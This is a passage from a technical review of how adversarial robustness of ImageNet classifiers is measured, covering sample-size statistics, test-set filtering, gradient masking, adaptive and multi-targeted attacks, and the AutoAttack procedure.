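Here $b-c$ is 8 in favour of plain adversarial training. Qin and colleagues don't give $b$ and $c$ separately. If the networks disagreed on 100 images, split 54 to 46, the standard error would be 1.0 points and the gap would still not be significant. For a gap of eight images to be significant at the usual 5% level, the two networks would have to disagree on no more than 12 of the 1,000, which is hard to believe of networks trained separately.

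The lead of local linearity regularization over plain adversarial training is safer. It is 7.3 points, or 3.3 standard errors even without pairing.

Anyone who publishes a list of which images survived lets later groups make the paired comparison. An accuracy alone does not.

### Leaving out the images a model gets wrong

Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an adversarial example must start from an image that the model classifies correctly. The condition makes sense when measuring an attack, because the attack didn't cause the mistakes the model was already making. But robust accuracy rises if a tester leaves out the images the model misclassifies without an attack. Feature denoising classifies 69.7% of images correctly before the attack, so its 38.9% robust accuracy at 4/255 becomes 38.9/69.7, or 56%, with the same network, attack and test set.

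This way of counting also rewards a model for having low clean accuracy. At 16/255 it reverses an order:

| Model at 16/255 | Correct under attack, of all images | Correct under attack, of images correct before it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature denoising | 7.5% | 11.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Local linearity regularization | 6.1% | 11.9% |

The gaps are too small to rank the models by either count. Local linearity regularization moves from last to first because it misclassifies almost half of the images without any attack, and the second count leaves those images out.

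*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) tested an early ImageNet defense on a filtered set of images. The defense resizes each image by a random amount and pads it with a random border before classification. Its designers considered it less meaningful to attack images that a network already gets wrong, so they drew 5,000 validation images at random from those that all four of their networks classified correctly. Clean accuracy was therefore 100% without the random layers; with them, it was between 97.3% and 99.3%. For their strongest attack, which had to fool 21 resizing and padding patterns at once, they cut the sample to 500 images. Their best model's accuracy under this attack was 86.1%.

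The standard error on 500 images is only 1.5 points, so chance matters less here than the filter. There seems to be no result for the full set under the same attack. Dong and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 77.0% for a version of the defense on 1,000 unfiltered images. If the defense still classified 86.1% of those correctly classified images correctly under attack, its accuracy over all images would be about two-thirds. This estimate is probably too high, because images that all four networks classify correctly are likely to be harder to attack than images that only some of them do. The filter alone therefore added about 20 points, regardless of any weakness in the attack. According to the contest report by Kurakin and colleagues, the method, combined with an adversarially trained model, took second place among the defenses in 2017, so many people have probably seen the paper.

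A large sample can still mislead if the images are badly selected. *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense* (2019) covers several filters that smooth an image before classification. For each filter, the researchers took the attacked images that the network classified correctly after smoothing, and kept more than 20,000 on which it was most confident. On the subset chosen with one filter, that filter scored 100% and another scored less than 90%. The standard error formula gives zero for the 100% score, even though that score is useless as an estimate of accuracy on ordinary images. The researchers openly described these subsets as "optimal", but a reader who saw only the sample size would be impressed.

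Filtering the test images the same way for every model can preserve the trends across models while making every percentage too high. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a study of 18 ImageNet models, includes a second analysis of the 327 images that all 18 classified correctly, and the trends matched those in the main results.

### Picking the best of several models

Suppose a group trains five equally good models, tests each on its own random sample, and reports the highest score. On average, the reported score is about 1.2 standard errors too high. At 47% accuracy, that is 1.8 percentage points with 1,000 images and 0.3 with 50,000. When all five models share the same sample, the bias is smaller because their scores rise and fall together.

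Xie and colleagues compared mean, median, bilateral and non-local filters on the validation images and reported the best version as their headline model. With 50,000 images, this selection can explain only a few tenths of a point of the 42.6%.

The cleaner solution is to select on one set of images and report on another. The 2018 contest did this by keeping its test images secret. The entry based on feature denoising scored 50.6%, the runner-up scored 40.8%, and every other team scored less than 10%. The winning entry used a different network and faced black-box attacks, so its result supports the method but does not confirm the 42.6% figure.

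### Smaller datasets in place of ImageNet

Even a correct result on another dataset can be a poor guide to ImageNet. A random guess is right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 but only 0.1% of the time on ImageNet. Under the strongest attack that Qin and colleagues ran on each dataset, local linearity regularization kept 52.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, but only 47.0% on ImageNet with half that budget.

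A method's performance on small images doesn't always carry over to ImageNet either. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, TRADES came within two points of local linearity regularization on one network (49.5% against 51.1%), but Qin and colleagues couldn't get competitive results from it on ImageNet. Pestana and colleagues say the JumpReLU defense works on CIFAR-10 and MNIST but not on ImageNet. ALP, by contrast, did much better on ImageNet. Kannan and colleagues reported gains over their adversarial training of 3.2 points on MNIST, 2.5 on SVHN (another set of small images), and 24 on ImageNet, though a weak baseline may partly explain the ImageNet gain.

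Results labeled "ImageNet" can also come from altered images. The released ALP model, for example, uses images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. A claim should give the image size and the number of classes along with the dataset's name.

### The worst attack on each image

Testers who run several attacks have to combine the results. Write $c_{ia}=1$ if the model classifies image $i$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. With $n$ images and $m$ attacks,

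$$\frac1n\sum_i\min_a c_{ia}\;\le\;\min_a\frac1n\sum_i c_{ia}\;\le\;\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i,a}c_{ia}.$$

The left-hand side is the per-image count that Carlini and colleagues recommend, the middle is the accuracy under the single attack that lowers it most, and the right-hand side is the average accuracy over all attacks. The average is a bad summary because adding a weak attack raises it, even though the attacker can still use the stronger ones.

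Xie and colleagues show how much the counting rule can matter. They attacked the winning defense of the 2017 contest with five attacks from the same contest and counted an image as correct only if the defense classified it correctly under all five. Accuracy was 0.04%, or 20 images out of 50,000. Without the two most damaging attacks, it was 13.4%. The defense must have scored at least 13.4% against each of the other three attacks, so its average over all five was at least 8%, or 200 times the 0.04% under the per-image rule. The budget was 32, twice the contest's maximum, which also lowered the winner's accuracy. Under the same rule, the feature denoising ResNet-152 scored 46.4% and its baseline 43.1%.

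ALP's 27.9% was its accuracy under the single most effective attack, not an average across attacks. Carlini and colleagues say that this figure is often very close to the per-image result, which counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack.

Results for randomized defenses can also be averaged over repeated runs. The accuracy reported for the random resizing defense is the mean of three runs, which is fair if the attacker gets one try. If every attacked image had an 86.1% chance of being classified correctly on each try, an attacker who could submit each image five times would fail on only 47% of them.

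### Cost and sample size

Qin and colleagues say they stopped at 1,000 images because of computing time. Their untargeted attack ran 200 steps from each of 20 starts, so it needed 4,000 gradient computations per image. Attacking all 50,000 images would have required 200 million for each of the six models they tested. Trying every wrong class in turn could have taken several days even with 50 GPUs.

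When computing time is short, it is much better to test fewer images than to shorten the search. The ten-step test of feature denoising on 50,000 images took 500,000 gradient computations, enough for 2,000 steps on 250 images. The ten-step test gave an accuracy of 55.7%, with a 95% margin of error of 0.4 points. The 2,000-step test would have given about 42.6%, with a margin of 6 points. The ten-step result looks far more precise, but it is 13 points too high.

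Recent defenses that clean an image with a diffusion model, a generative model that removes noise in many small steps, make each attack step much slower. *NADD* (2026) describes one such defense, in which cleaning can take up to several hundred steps, and reports robust accuracy on a fixed random subset of 512 images. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) uses 512 images for the same reason. The practice follows *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which compared results on 512 random images with published benchmark results and found differences below 1.5 points for most models. This suggests that the subset introduces little bias, but at 47% accuracy the 95% margin of error on 512 images is still 4.3 points, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence without a paired comparison.

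For ImageNet, *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) instead describes a sample of five random images per class. Balancing the classes reduces sampling error somewhat, because accuracy under attack varies a lot between them, from below 20% for the worst class to almost 100% for the best in the smoothing study. If class accuracies were spread evenly over that range, a balanced sample would have a standard error about 12% smaller than a simple random sample of the same size.

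For a single accuracy near 50%, the number of images needed for a 95% margin of $h$ is roughly $1/h^2$. A margin of 3 points takes about 1,100 images and a margin of 1 point takes about 10,000. To compare two models, the tester should first decide how small a lead matters. The figures below give an 80% chance of detecting a real lead at the 5% level, assuming accuracies near 50% and models that disagree on 10% of the images:

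| Real lead | Same images for both models | Separate samples |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 310 | 1,600 each |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 9,800 each |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 39,000 each |

The tester should draw the images at random before running any attack, keep any the model misclassifies, and publish the list. Clean accuracy on the sample should then be close to clean accuracy on all 50,000 images, which is quick to check. If the 0.8-point gap between feature denoising and plain adversarial training at 4/255 is real, confirming it under these assumptions would take about 12,000 images.

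## Fitting the attack to the defense

An attack chosen in advance can fail, however long it runs, even when the network has plenty of adversarial examples. This happened with the 2017 defense that randomly resizes and pads each image. Its designers attacked it using a fixed group of resizing and padding patterns, and the defense kept 32.8% accuracy with an ordinary Inception v3 behind the random layers. Athalye and colleagues rewrote the attack to work against random patterns in general, and accuracy fell to 0.0% at a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

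They used an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defense is complete, using everything known about that defense and limited only by the threat model. A fixed attack shows only whether the defense stops that particular attack.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give the name "obscurity" to the gap between what an attack measures and the truth. In terms of accuracy, it is

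$$\hat R_A(\epsilon)-R(\epsilon).$$

Nobody can compute this gap exactly, but they argue it is easier to reason about than robustness. The tester has to ask whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the model had any.

### Defenses that break the gradient

PGD relies on a gradient that guides it toward adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues found three ways defenses deprive it of one, and a remedy for each.

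Some defenses contain a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding pixel values or compressing the image. If $g$ is such a step and $g(x)$ looks much like $x$, the attacker runs $g$ normally but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\Big|_{x=\hat x}\approx\nabla_x f(x)\Big|_{x=g(\hat x)}.$$

The result is slightly wrong at every step, so the attack may need more steps, but the errors tend to average out.

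Randomized defenses give a different gradient each time. An attack that uses one random draw, or a small fixed group of draws, finds a change that works for those draws and perhaps no others. The remedy is to average over fresh draws of the random transformation $t$ at each step, using the fact that

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big].$$

This approach broke the random resizing defense, whose designers had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the defense misclassified the image ten times out of ten, and they still reached the target class on every image.

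The third kind runs the image through a long chain of computation, such as a generative model that cleans it in many steps. Gradients passed back through the chain can shrink toward zero or become extremely large. The attacker can search over a different set of variables that avoids the chain, or use the first remedy to skip it.

A second ImageNet defense in the study combined several of these problems. It dropped random pixels and filled them in again, or rebuilt the image from patches of clean photographs. Its strongest versions had kept over 60% accuracy in the designers' tests. With the first two remedies together, accuracy was 0%, at the smallest budget the designers had considered. (That budget limited the overall size of the change, not the change to each pixel.)

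Uesato and colleagues attacked both defenses at a budget of 2/255, along with the denoiser that won the 2017 contest. They first repeated the kind of test each defense had originally passed:

| ImageNet defense at 2/255 | Original kind of test | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Image transformations | 15% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 36% | under 1% |
| Denoiser | 75% | 0% |

The defense that looked best was worth no more than the others.

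### Signs of gradient masking

A tester who doesn't know in advance that a defense breaks the gradient can look for results that a working attack could not produce. Athalye and colleagues list five, and Carlini and colleagues turn them into checks:

| Sign | Why it points to a bad attack | Check |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step beats many | Many steps can cover everything one step does | Plot the loss at each step; if it doesn't mostly move the right way, try smaller steps |
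| A gradient-free or transferred attack beats the white-box attack | A white-box attacker could have used those attacks too | Compare image by image, and study the images that only the weaker attacker breaks |
| Random noise breaks images that the gradient attack doesn't | The gradient should lead to what blind search can find | Try a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred images |
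| A larger budget doesn't break more images | It permits every smaller change as well | Plot accuracy against budget |
| Accuracy stays above guessing however large the budget | The attacker could replace the picture | Extend the plot to half the pixel scale or beyond |

The last sign still appeared in a paper from 2019. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defense in which many two-way classifiers vote. The defense's paper reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to half the pixel scale, which is enough to turn any image solid grey. Tramèr and colleagues changed the loss and removed some operations that made the gradient brittle. Accuracy then fell to 5% at a limit one-sixteenth as large.

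For the second sign, the best ImageNet data come from the 2017 paper on ensemble adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues took five networks, computed one-step attacks on each, and tried the resulting images on all five. The table gives error rates on 10,000 images at 16/256:

| Network under attack | Attack computed on the network itself | Best attack transferred from another network |
|---|---|---|
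| Inception v4 | 60.2% | 39.2% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 43.8% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | 50.7% | 38.0% |
| Inception v3, one-step adversarial training | 26.6% | 36.3% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step adversarial training | 21.4% | 31.0% |

The attacker does much better against the three ordinary networks when using the target's own gradient, but does better against the two networks trained on one-step attacks when using another network's gradient. The training also made attacks computed on those two networks weaker against other networks. Images computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 fooled Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for images computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

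Gradient-free attacks provide the other half of this check. The one that Uesato and colleagues used, SPSA, draws a random pattern $v$ in which every entry is +1 or −1, and compares the loss a short distance $c$ to either side of the image:

$$\hat g=\frac{L(x+cv)-L(x-cv)}{2c}\,v.$$

The estimate $\hat g$, averaged over many patterns, replaces the gradient in PGD. Computing it requires only the model's outputs, so the attack still works when the defense includes a step that has no gradient. The estimate also measures how the loss changes over a finite distance rather than at a single point, so small bumps in the loss distort it less than they distort the gradient. Carlini and colleagues also recommend a second, much slower type of attack that uses only the predicted label, so it still works if the defense hides or distorts its confidence scores. They warn that randomized defenses can make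 gradient-free attacks fail too.

A defense can pass these checks and still not be robust. The 2016 network trained on one-step attacks passes the first because its accuracy falls from 73.9% under a one-step attack to 1.5% under a many-step one. ALP passes the second because Kannan and colleagues measured lower accuracy under white-box attacks (27.9%) than under black-box ones (46.7%), yet its released model failed under a longer attack. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test, and argue that some defenses mask gradients without showing the usual signs. Athalye and colleagues had said from the start that the list might not cover every case.

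### The loss the attack climbs

The attack can also fail because it maximizes the wrong quantity. Write $z_i$ for the raw score of class $i$ and $y$ for the true class. Most attacks use the training loss, cross-entropy:

$$L_{\text{CE}}=-z_y+\log\sum_i e^{z_i}.$$

The main alternative is the margin loss, the gap between the best wrong class and the right one:

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\max_{i\ne y}z_i-z_y.$$

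The margin loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, and with 1,000 classes it can be higher for a correctly classified image than for a misclassified one. Suppose that all 999 wrong classes score 5 below the right one. The model classifies the image correctly, and the cross-entropy is 2.05. If instead one wrong class scores 0.1 above the right one and the rest are far behind, the model is wrong, but the cross-entropy is only 0.74. The first image is therefore the better result for an attack that maximizes cross-entropy. Such an attack can use its perturbation budget to raise the scores of hundreds of wrong classes when it only needs to raise one above the right class.

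Cross-entropy also flattens when the model is confident. If the right class's logit is 10 higher than that of its only serious rival, a small change in that gap changes cross-entropy about 22,000 times less than it changes the margin loss. The gradient's size doesn't affect an attack that uses only its signs, unless the gradient is so small that rounding errors make those signs unreliable.

Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found cross-entropy and margin loss about equally good on most models, with margin loss sometimes slightly better. They also reported that the usual combination of cross-entropy, sign-based steps and a fixed step size of about a tenth of the perturbation budget was never the best setting on any dataset or model they had tried in a year, including ImageNet.

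Using the margin loss alone can also overstate robustness. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that the margin loss was the most reliable single loss on average but did worse than cross-entropy on some models. Switching between the two losses during one run lowered measured accuracy by about one more point on average.

Some defenses require an attack with a loss function designed for them. One of the thirteen defenses in the 2020 study trained its network on the distance between the output and a fixed point for each class, instead of on cross-entropy. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy therefore optimizes a loss the network was never trained on. Tramèr and colleagues used the distances to those points as the attack's loss, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% at a perturbation size of about 8/255.

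### Trying every wrong class

The multi-targeted attack runs a separate search for each wrong class $t$, with the loss

$$L_t=z_t-z_y,\qquad t\ne y,$$

and counts the image as broken if any of the searches succeeds. Despite its name, it is an untargeted attack, because any wrong class will do. It doesn't even have a different maximum from the margin loss, since

$$\max_{\delta}\max_{t\ne y}(z_t-z_y)=\max_{t\ne y}\max_{\delta}(z_t-z_y).$$

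Only the path differs. The margin loss follows whichever wrong class is ahead at the moment, and that class may be a dead end.

Gowal and colleagues explain this with a model that has one input and three classes. To put numbers on their example, let the change $\delta$ run from −1 to 1, and let the two wrong classes trail the right one by

$$z_1-z_0=-1+0.9\,\delta,\qquad z_2-z_0=-1-1.1\,\delta.$$

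Class 1 comes closest to the correct class at $\delta=1$, where it is still 0.1 behind. Class 2 is 0.1 ahead of the correct class at $\delta=-1$. An attack on the margin loss that starts to the right of zero follows class 1, the leading wrong class there, to $\delta=1$ and fails. If it starts to the left, it follows class 2 to $\delta=-1$ and succeeds. It therefore succeeds half the time with one random start and 75% of the time with two. The multi-targeted attack always succeeds because it runs a separate search for each class.

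This model is linear, so nothing masks its gradient, but an ordinary untargeted attack still overstates its robustness. Gowal and colleagues repeated the experiment with a million random linear models of this size. With two starts, the ordinary attack found 96.16% of the inputs that could be broken. It found all of them when both wrong classes were within reach, but only 92.39% when just one was. The ordinary attack therefore overstates robustness most when few wrong classes are within reach, as happens with a good defense.

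They also proved that if the network is linear within the budget, one search per wrong class finds the worst permitted change. Adversarially trained networks tend to be close to linear around each image, which is probably why this attack works well on them. On a well-known MNIST network that is far from linear, the ordinary attack with many restarts was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for the per-class attack.

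Qin and colleagues used the attack on CIFAR-10, where there are only nine wrong classes. These are their results for one network design at 8/255:

| Training | 20 sign-based steps | Untargeted, margin loss | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 57.94% | 55.26% | 49.79% |
| Local linearity regularization | 56.44% | 54.95% | 52.81% |
| TRADES | 53.03% | 51.65% | 50.53% |

The untargeted attack was already a strong one, and it put adversarial training first. The multi-targeted attack took another 5.47 points off that network, or 547 of the 10,000 test images, and put it last. Qin and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may mask gradients to some degree. That may be right, but the linear example shows that a drop of this kind doesn't require masking. (The new order also favours their own method.)

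The same test would have taken too much compute on ImageNet. Running 200 steps from each of 20 starts for each of the 999 wrong classes requires almost 4 million gradient computations per image.

Gowal and colleagues offer a cheaper version that searches only for the $T$ wrong classes with the highest scores:

$$\mathcal{T}=\big\{t\ne y:\ \text{fewer than } T \text{ wrong classes score above } t\big\}.$$

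With the same steps and starts, $T=2$ takes 8,000 gradient computations per image and $T=10$ takes 40,000, or 1% of the full attack. The smaller attack can miss an image whose only reachable class ranks low at the start, but it targets the classes most likely to succeed. For a photo of a husky, the first target would probably be "malamute".

They ran this version on ImageNet at 16/255 and gave the ordinary untargeted attack the same amount of computation. Even targeting only the two most likely classes lowered accuracy further on all three networks they tried, two of which were published by Xie and colleagues. The feature denoising network was more robust than the plain one under the ordinary attack, but the two were level under the multi-targeted attack.

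Gowal and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that feature denoising does resist random targets better, which leaves fewer wrong classes within reach, so the ordinary attack misses more of its adversarial examples. They say their result doesn't contradict the lead that Xie and colleagues measured with random targets, because the attacker's goal was different. If any misclassification counts as a failure, though, feature denoising's small lead under untargeted attacks could be due to chance, and may also be an artefact of the attack.

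### The transferred attacks on ensemble adversarial training

Ensemble adversarial training claimed robustness only against black-box attackers, so its score depended on which networks supplied the attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues supported the method with a theorem. Roughly, a model that withstands attacks from the fixed networks used in training will also have limited error under a future black-box attack, provided that attack is not much stronger on average. The guarantee depends mostly on this condition, and their tests could cover only the attacks they thought to include.

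In March 2018 Kannan and colleagues computed attacks on their own ALP network and tried them on an Inception v3 trained with ensemble adversarial training. Accuracy fell from 66.6% to 47.1%. (The 73.0% headline figure from 2017 is presumably for a different network.) The budget was still at most 16/255 and the attacker still knew nothing about the defended model, so the drop came from using a better source network.

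They suspected that the source mattered because it had gone through many-step adversarial training. They said the attacks in the 2017 tests all came from networks trained with at most one or two attack steps, and that earlier results on small images suggested attacks from robust networks transfer better. Their explanation seems reasonable, but they didn't compare ALP with a source network that differed only in the number of training steps.

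The strongest of their transferred attacks aimed at a random class. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) had found that untargeted attacks transfer well between ImageNet networks, while few targeted attacks produce their target class on the second network. An attack that misses its target can still cause an error, and any error lowers accuracy. An untargeted attack from the same source might therefore have lowered accuracy below 47.1%, though nobody seems to have reported one.

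ALP kept 46.7% accuracy in the black-box tests, so the two defenses ended up level. The paper showed that a set of transferred attacks was weak, but its own headline white-box result relied on ten-step attacks.

Carlini and colleagues later advised testers to choose a source network that is as similar as possible to the defended one and trained on the same images. If the defense adds layers to a standard network, the standard network is a good source to try first. They also suggested using a strong adversarially trained source, and attacks that fool several sources at once.

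### Guidance from 2018 to 2020

In separate papers from February 2018, Athalye and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues independently showed that defenses with published white-box or transfer results had little or no robustness. Athalye and colleagues asked that every defense proposal include an attempted adaptive attack, and compared a final adaptive attack to scoring a model on test data it has never seen. If the designers change the defense afterwards, the attack has to account for the new version.

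The same paper contains the advice on random targets that Kannan and colleagues followed when designing ALP. In the conference version, the next sentence adds that for a defender "the harder task is to argue robustness to untargeted attacks", which makes the advice agree with what Engstrom and colleagues argued a few months later. Kannan and colleagues may have read an earlier version without that sentence.

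The checklist by Carlini and colleagues followed in February 2019. It groups mistakes by how much damage they do. The most serious group includes leaving out adaptive attacks, attacking only part of the defense, and using a loss that doesn't aim at misclassification. The second group includes leaving out gradient-free and transferred attacks. The third group covers pitfalls that affect fewer defenses, and it includes the item on the attacker's goal: "Use both targeted and untargeted attacks during evaluation", with a further instruction to "state explicitly which attack type is being used".

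The list places the choice between targeted and untargeted attacks low, even though it separates 42.6% from 7.5% on the feature denoising network. However, the first group of items also includes stating the attacker's goal in the threat model, which partly covers this choice. Carlini and colleagues recommend running both types because, although an untargeted attack is easier in theory, many such attacks only reduce confidence in the correct class, while a targeted attack increases confidence in another class, which sometimes works better. They also warn against following the list mechanically. They expect that some useless defenses would satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest defenses of the time did not.

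By 2020 designers had largely accepted that defenses should be tested with adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that almost no new defenses were tested this way in 2017, one third were in 2018 and nearly all were in 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one. Many of the designers had reused an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defense, without working out what attack the new one required.

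One of the thirteen defenses adds random noise to an image and flags it as an attack if the scores change too much. Ordinary attacks produce images that are either more or less sensitive to noise than natural photographs, so the defense catches them. Tramèr and colleagues chose two known techniques to suit this defense. They picked a clean image from another class and searched for a change that gave the attacked image the same scores, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 17%. Also averaging over the noise reduced it to 0%.

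They also note in a footnote that researchers who propose an attack usually report targeted results, while those who propose a defense usually report untargeted ones, so that each side takes on the harder task. The headline ImageNet results for ALP and feature denoising in 2018 were targeted, even though both methods were proposed as defenses.

### What an adaptive test costs

An adaptive attack can take a lot of computation. One of the thirteen defenses sets all but the largest signals in each layer to zero, so even tiny changes to the image make the output jump. To smooth out the jumps, Tramèr and colleagues estimated each gradient from 20,000 small changes to the image and took 100 steps. The attack required at least 2 million passes through the network per image and lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 0.16%.

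Limiting the attacker's computing time would not make such a defense better. Athalye and colleagues point out that if one defense takes ten times as long to attack as another but fails on the same images, it is no more robust.

People's time is often the tighter limit. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the 2018 defenses as attacking them. Researchers have since avoided much of that work by releasing their code, and all thirteen groups in the 2020 study had published theirs or supplied it on request. Even so, Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that only one paper re-examined existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

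A fixed set of attacks such as AutoAttack takes no design work, so it is a good minimum test, but it isn't tailored to defenses its designers never saw. The 2020 study concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", since no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. That judgment predates language models that can write and run research code. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark, tests whether such models can break published defenses without human help.

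If an automated attacker succeeded, anyone could easily verify it by running the altered images through the defense and checking that no pixel had changed by more than the budget allows. A failed attack would be as hard to interpret as a failed PGD run.

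## How ImageNet robustness is evaluated now

A group with a new ImageNet defense can now start from a standard test instead of designing its own. The group runs AutoAttack at a budget of 4/255, counts any wrong class as a failure, and compares the result with those on the RobustBench leaderboard. If the defense has an unusual component, the group should also write an adaptive attack against it.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even researchers who tried to follow the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues could evaluate their defenses poorly. They blamed the need to retune attacks for every new defense, so they built AutoAttack, which requires no tuning. On 49 deterministic models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the designers had reported for all but one. The drop was more than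 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

### The procedure

AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence:

1. Take a sample of validation images and record clean accuracy. An image that the model already gets wrong counts as a failure.
2. On the rest, run APGD (Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size) for 100 steps with the cross-entropy loss, aiming at any wrong class.
3. On the images that survive, run APGD again with a different loss, taking 100 steps toward each of nine target classes.
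4. On the remaining images, run FAB, a minimum-norm attack, toward nine target classes.
5. On what is left, run Square Attack, which uses only the model's scores and no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 queries, trying random changes and keeping the ones that help.
6. Divide the number of images that survived everything by the number in the sample.

Each attack runs only on the images that withstood the previous one, so the result is the per-image worst case that Carlini and colleagues had asked for. An image that withstands every attack has been through 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

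*RobustBench*, the guide by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that comes with the leaderboard's software, shows part of this sequence on 50 images from CIFAR-10. The model classified 46 of them correctly. A first APGD attack made it misclassify 19 of those, and a second added one more, which left 26 correct, or 52% of the sample. The same model scores 59.53% in the full evaluation. Using two attacks instead of four cannot lower the score, so the gap must come from the tiny sample. A tester who runs only some of AutoAttack's components should say so and not report the result as AutoAttack.

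Croce and Hein also reported results for each component alone. The middle column below gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 1,000 images at 4/255. This is the only ImageNet model in their main comparison for L-infinity budgets. The last column gives the largest gap, across the 49 models, between each component and the best component on the same model.

| Attack | ResNet-50 on ImageNet | Worst failure |
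|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 31.0% | 89 points |
| APGD, nine targets | 27.7% | under 12 points |
| FAB, nine targets | 28.4% | 59 points |
| Square Attack | 46.8% | 70 points |
| All four | 27.6% | |

The model's designers had reported 33.4%. On this network, the full set of attacks breaks only one more image than APGD with nine targets does alone. Using a variety of attacks matters for more unusual models. One CIFAR-10 defense kept 89.48% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but 0.00% against APGD with targets.

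### A step size that adjusts itself

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size, which a tester has to choose by trial and error. APGD starts with large steps to explore the permitted range and shortens them when they stop improving the attack.

APGD's first step size is twice the budget, or 8/255 at a budget of 4/255. With plain PGD, steps this large would move each pixel value from one edge of its range to the other. APGD adds three-quarters of the new gradient step to a quarter of the previous move, so values can also land in between.

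In a run of 100 steps, the attack reviews its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each review it halves the step size if either of these holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last review raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last review, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

Whenever the search halves its step size, it restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. At the first review, it halves the step size to 4/255 if fewer than 17 of the 22 steps raised the loss. A run that halves at each of the first seven reviews takes its last steps at about 0.06/255.

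Because the reviews come at fixed fractions of the run, the number of steps is the only setting, and AutoAttack fixes that too. A run of 1,000 steps explores for 220 steps before its first review. Its loss rises more slowly at first than in a short run but ends higher.

Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD that used the same number of steps. With cross-entropy loss, APGD gave a lower accuracy than the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. The average difference was small: accuracy was 54.00% under APGD and 54.84% under the best single version of PGD. APGD's main benefit is that it achieves this without anyone having to choose a step size.

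### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 doesn't change which class it predicts, but it raises the network's confidence to nearly 100% and makes the cross-entropy gradient so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The network then looks robust to an attack that follows this gradient.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy. APGD with cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only to 79.67%, while the full AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant before attacking made ordinary PGD with cross-entropy far more effective.

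The margin loss keeps a usable gradient here, but its size still depends on the scale, so an extreme rescaling could in principle cause trouble there as well. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by another gap between scores. Write $z_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th highest score. Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is

$$L_{\text{DLR}}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}.$$

Suppose a network scores a photograph 10 for husky (the right class), 8 for malamute and 3 for the next class. The loss is −(10 − 8)/(10 − 3) = −2/7, or about −0.29. Multiplying every score by 1,000 multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by 1,000, so the loss is still −0.29. Adding the same number to every score also leaves it unchanged. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and is positive only when the model is wrong.

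For a target class $t$, the formula needs a small change:

$$L_{\text{DLR}}^{\,t}=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\big(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)}\big)}.$$

Without the fourth-highest score in the denominator, the attack would stall whenever the correct class ranked first and the target class third. The numerator and denominator would both be the gap between those two classes' scores, so the loss would always be −1 and its gradient would be zero.

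### Why an untargeted test uses target classes

Two of AutoAttack's four components aim at chosen wrong classes, but the targets only guide the search, and any misclassification along the way counts as a success. The targets are the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image, unlike the random targets of 2018. For a husky, they would probably include malamute.

This is the idea behind the multi-targeted attack, and it lowers accuracy here too. On the ResNet-50 above, APGD with the DLR loss left 32.0% accuracy without targets and 27.7% with them. Targets helped in 35 of 36 cases across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet. The targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one only five, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation. But Gowal and colleagues had already found that targets help on ImageNet when both attacks get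 equal computation.

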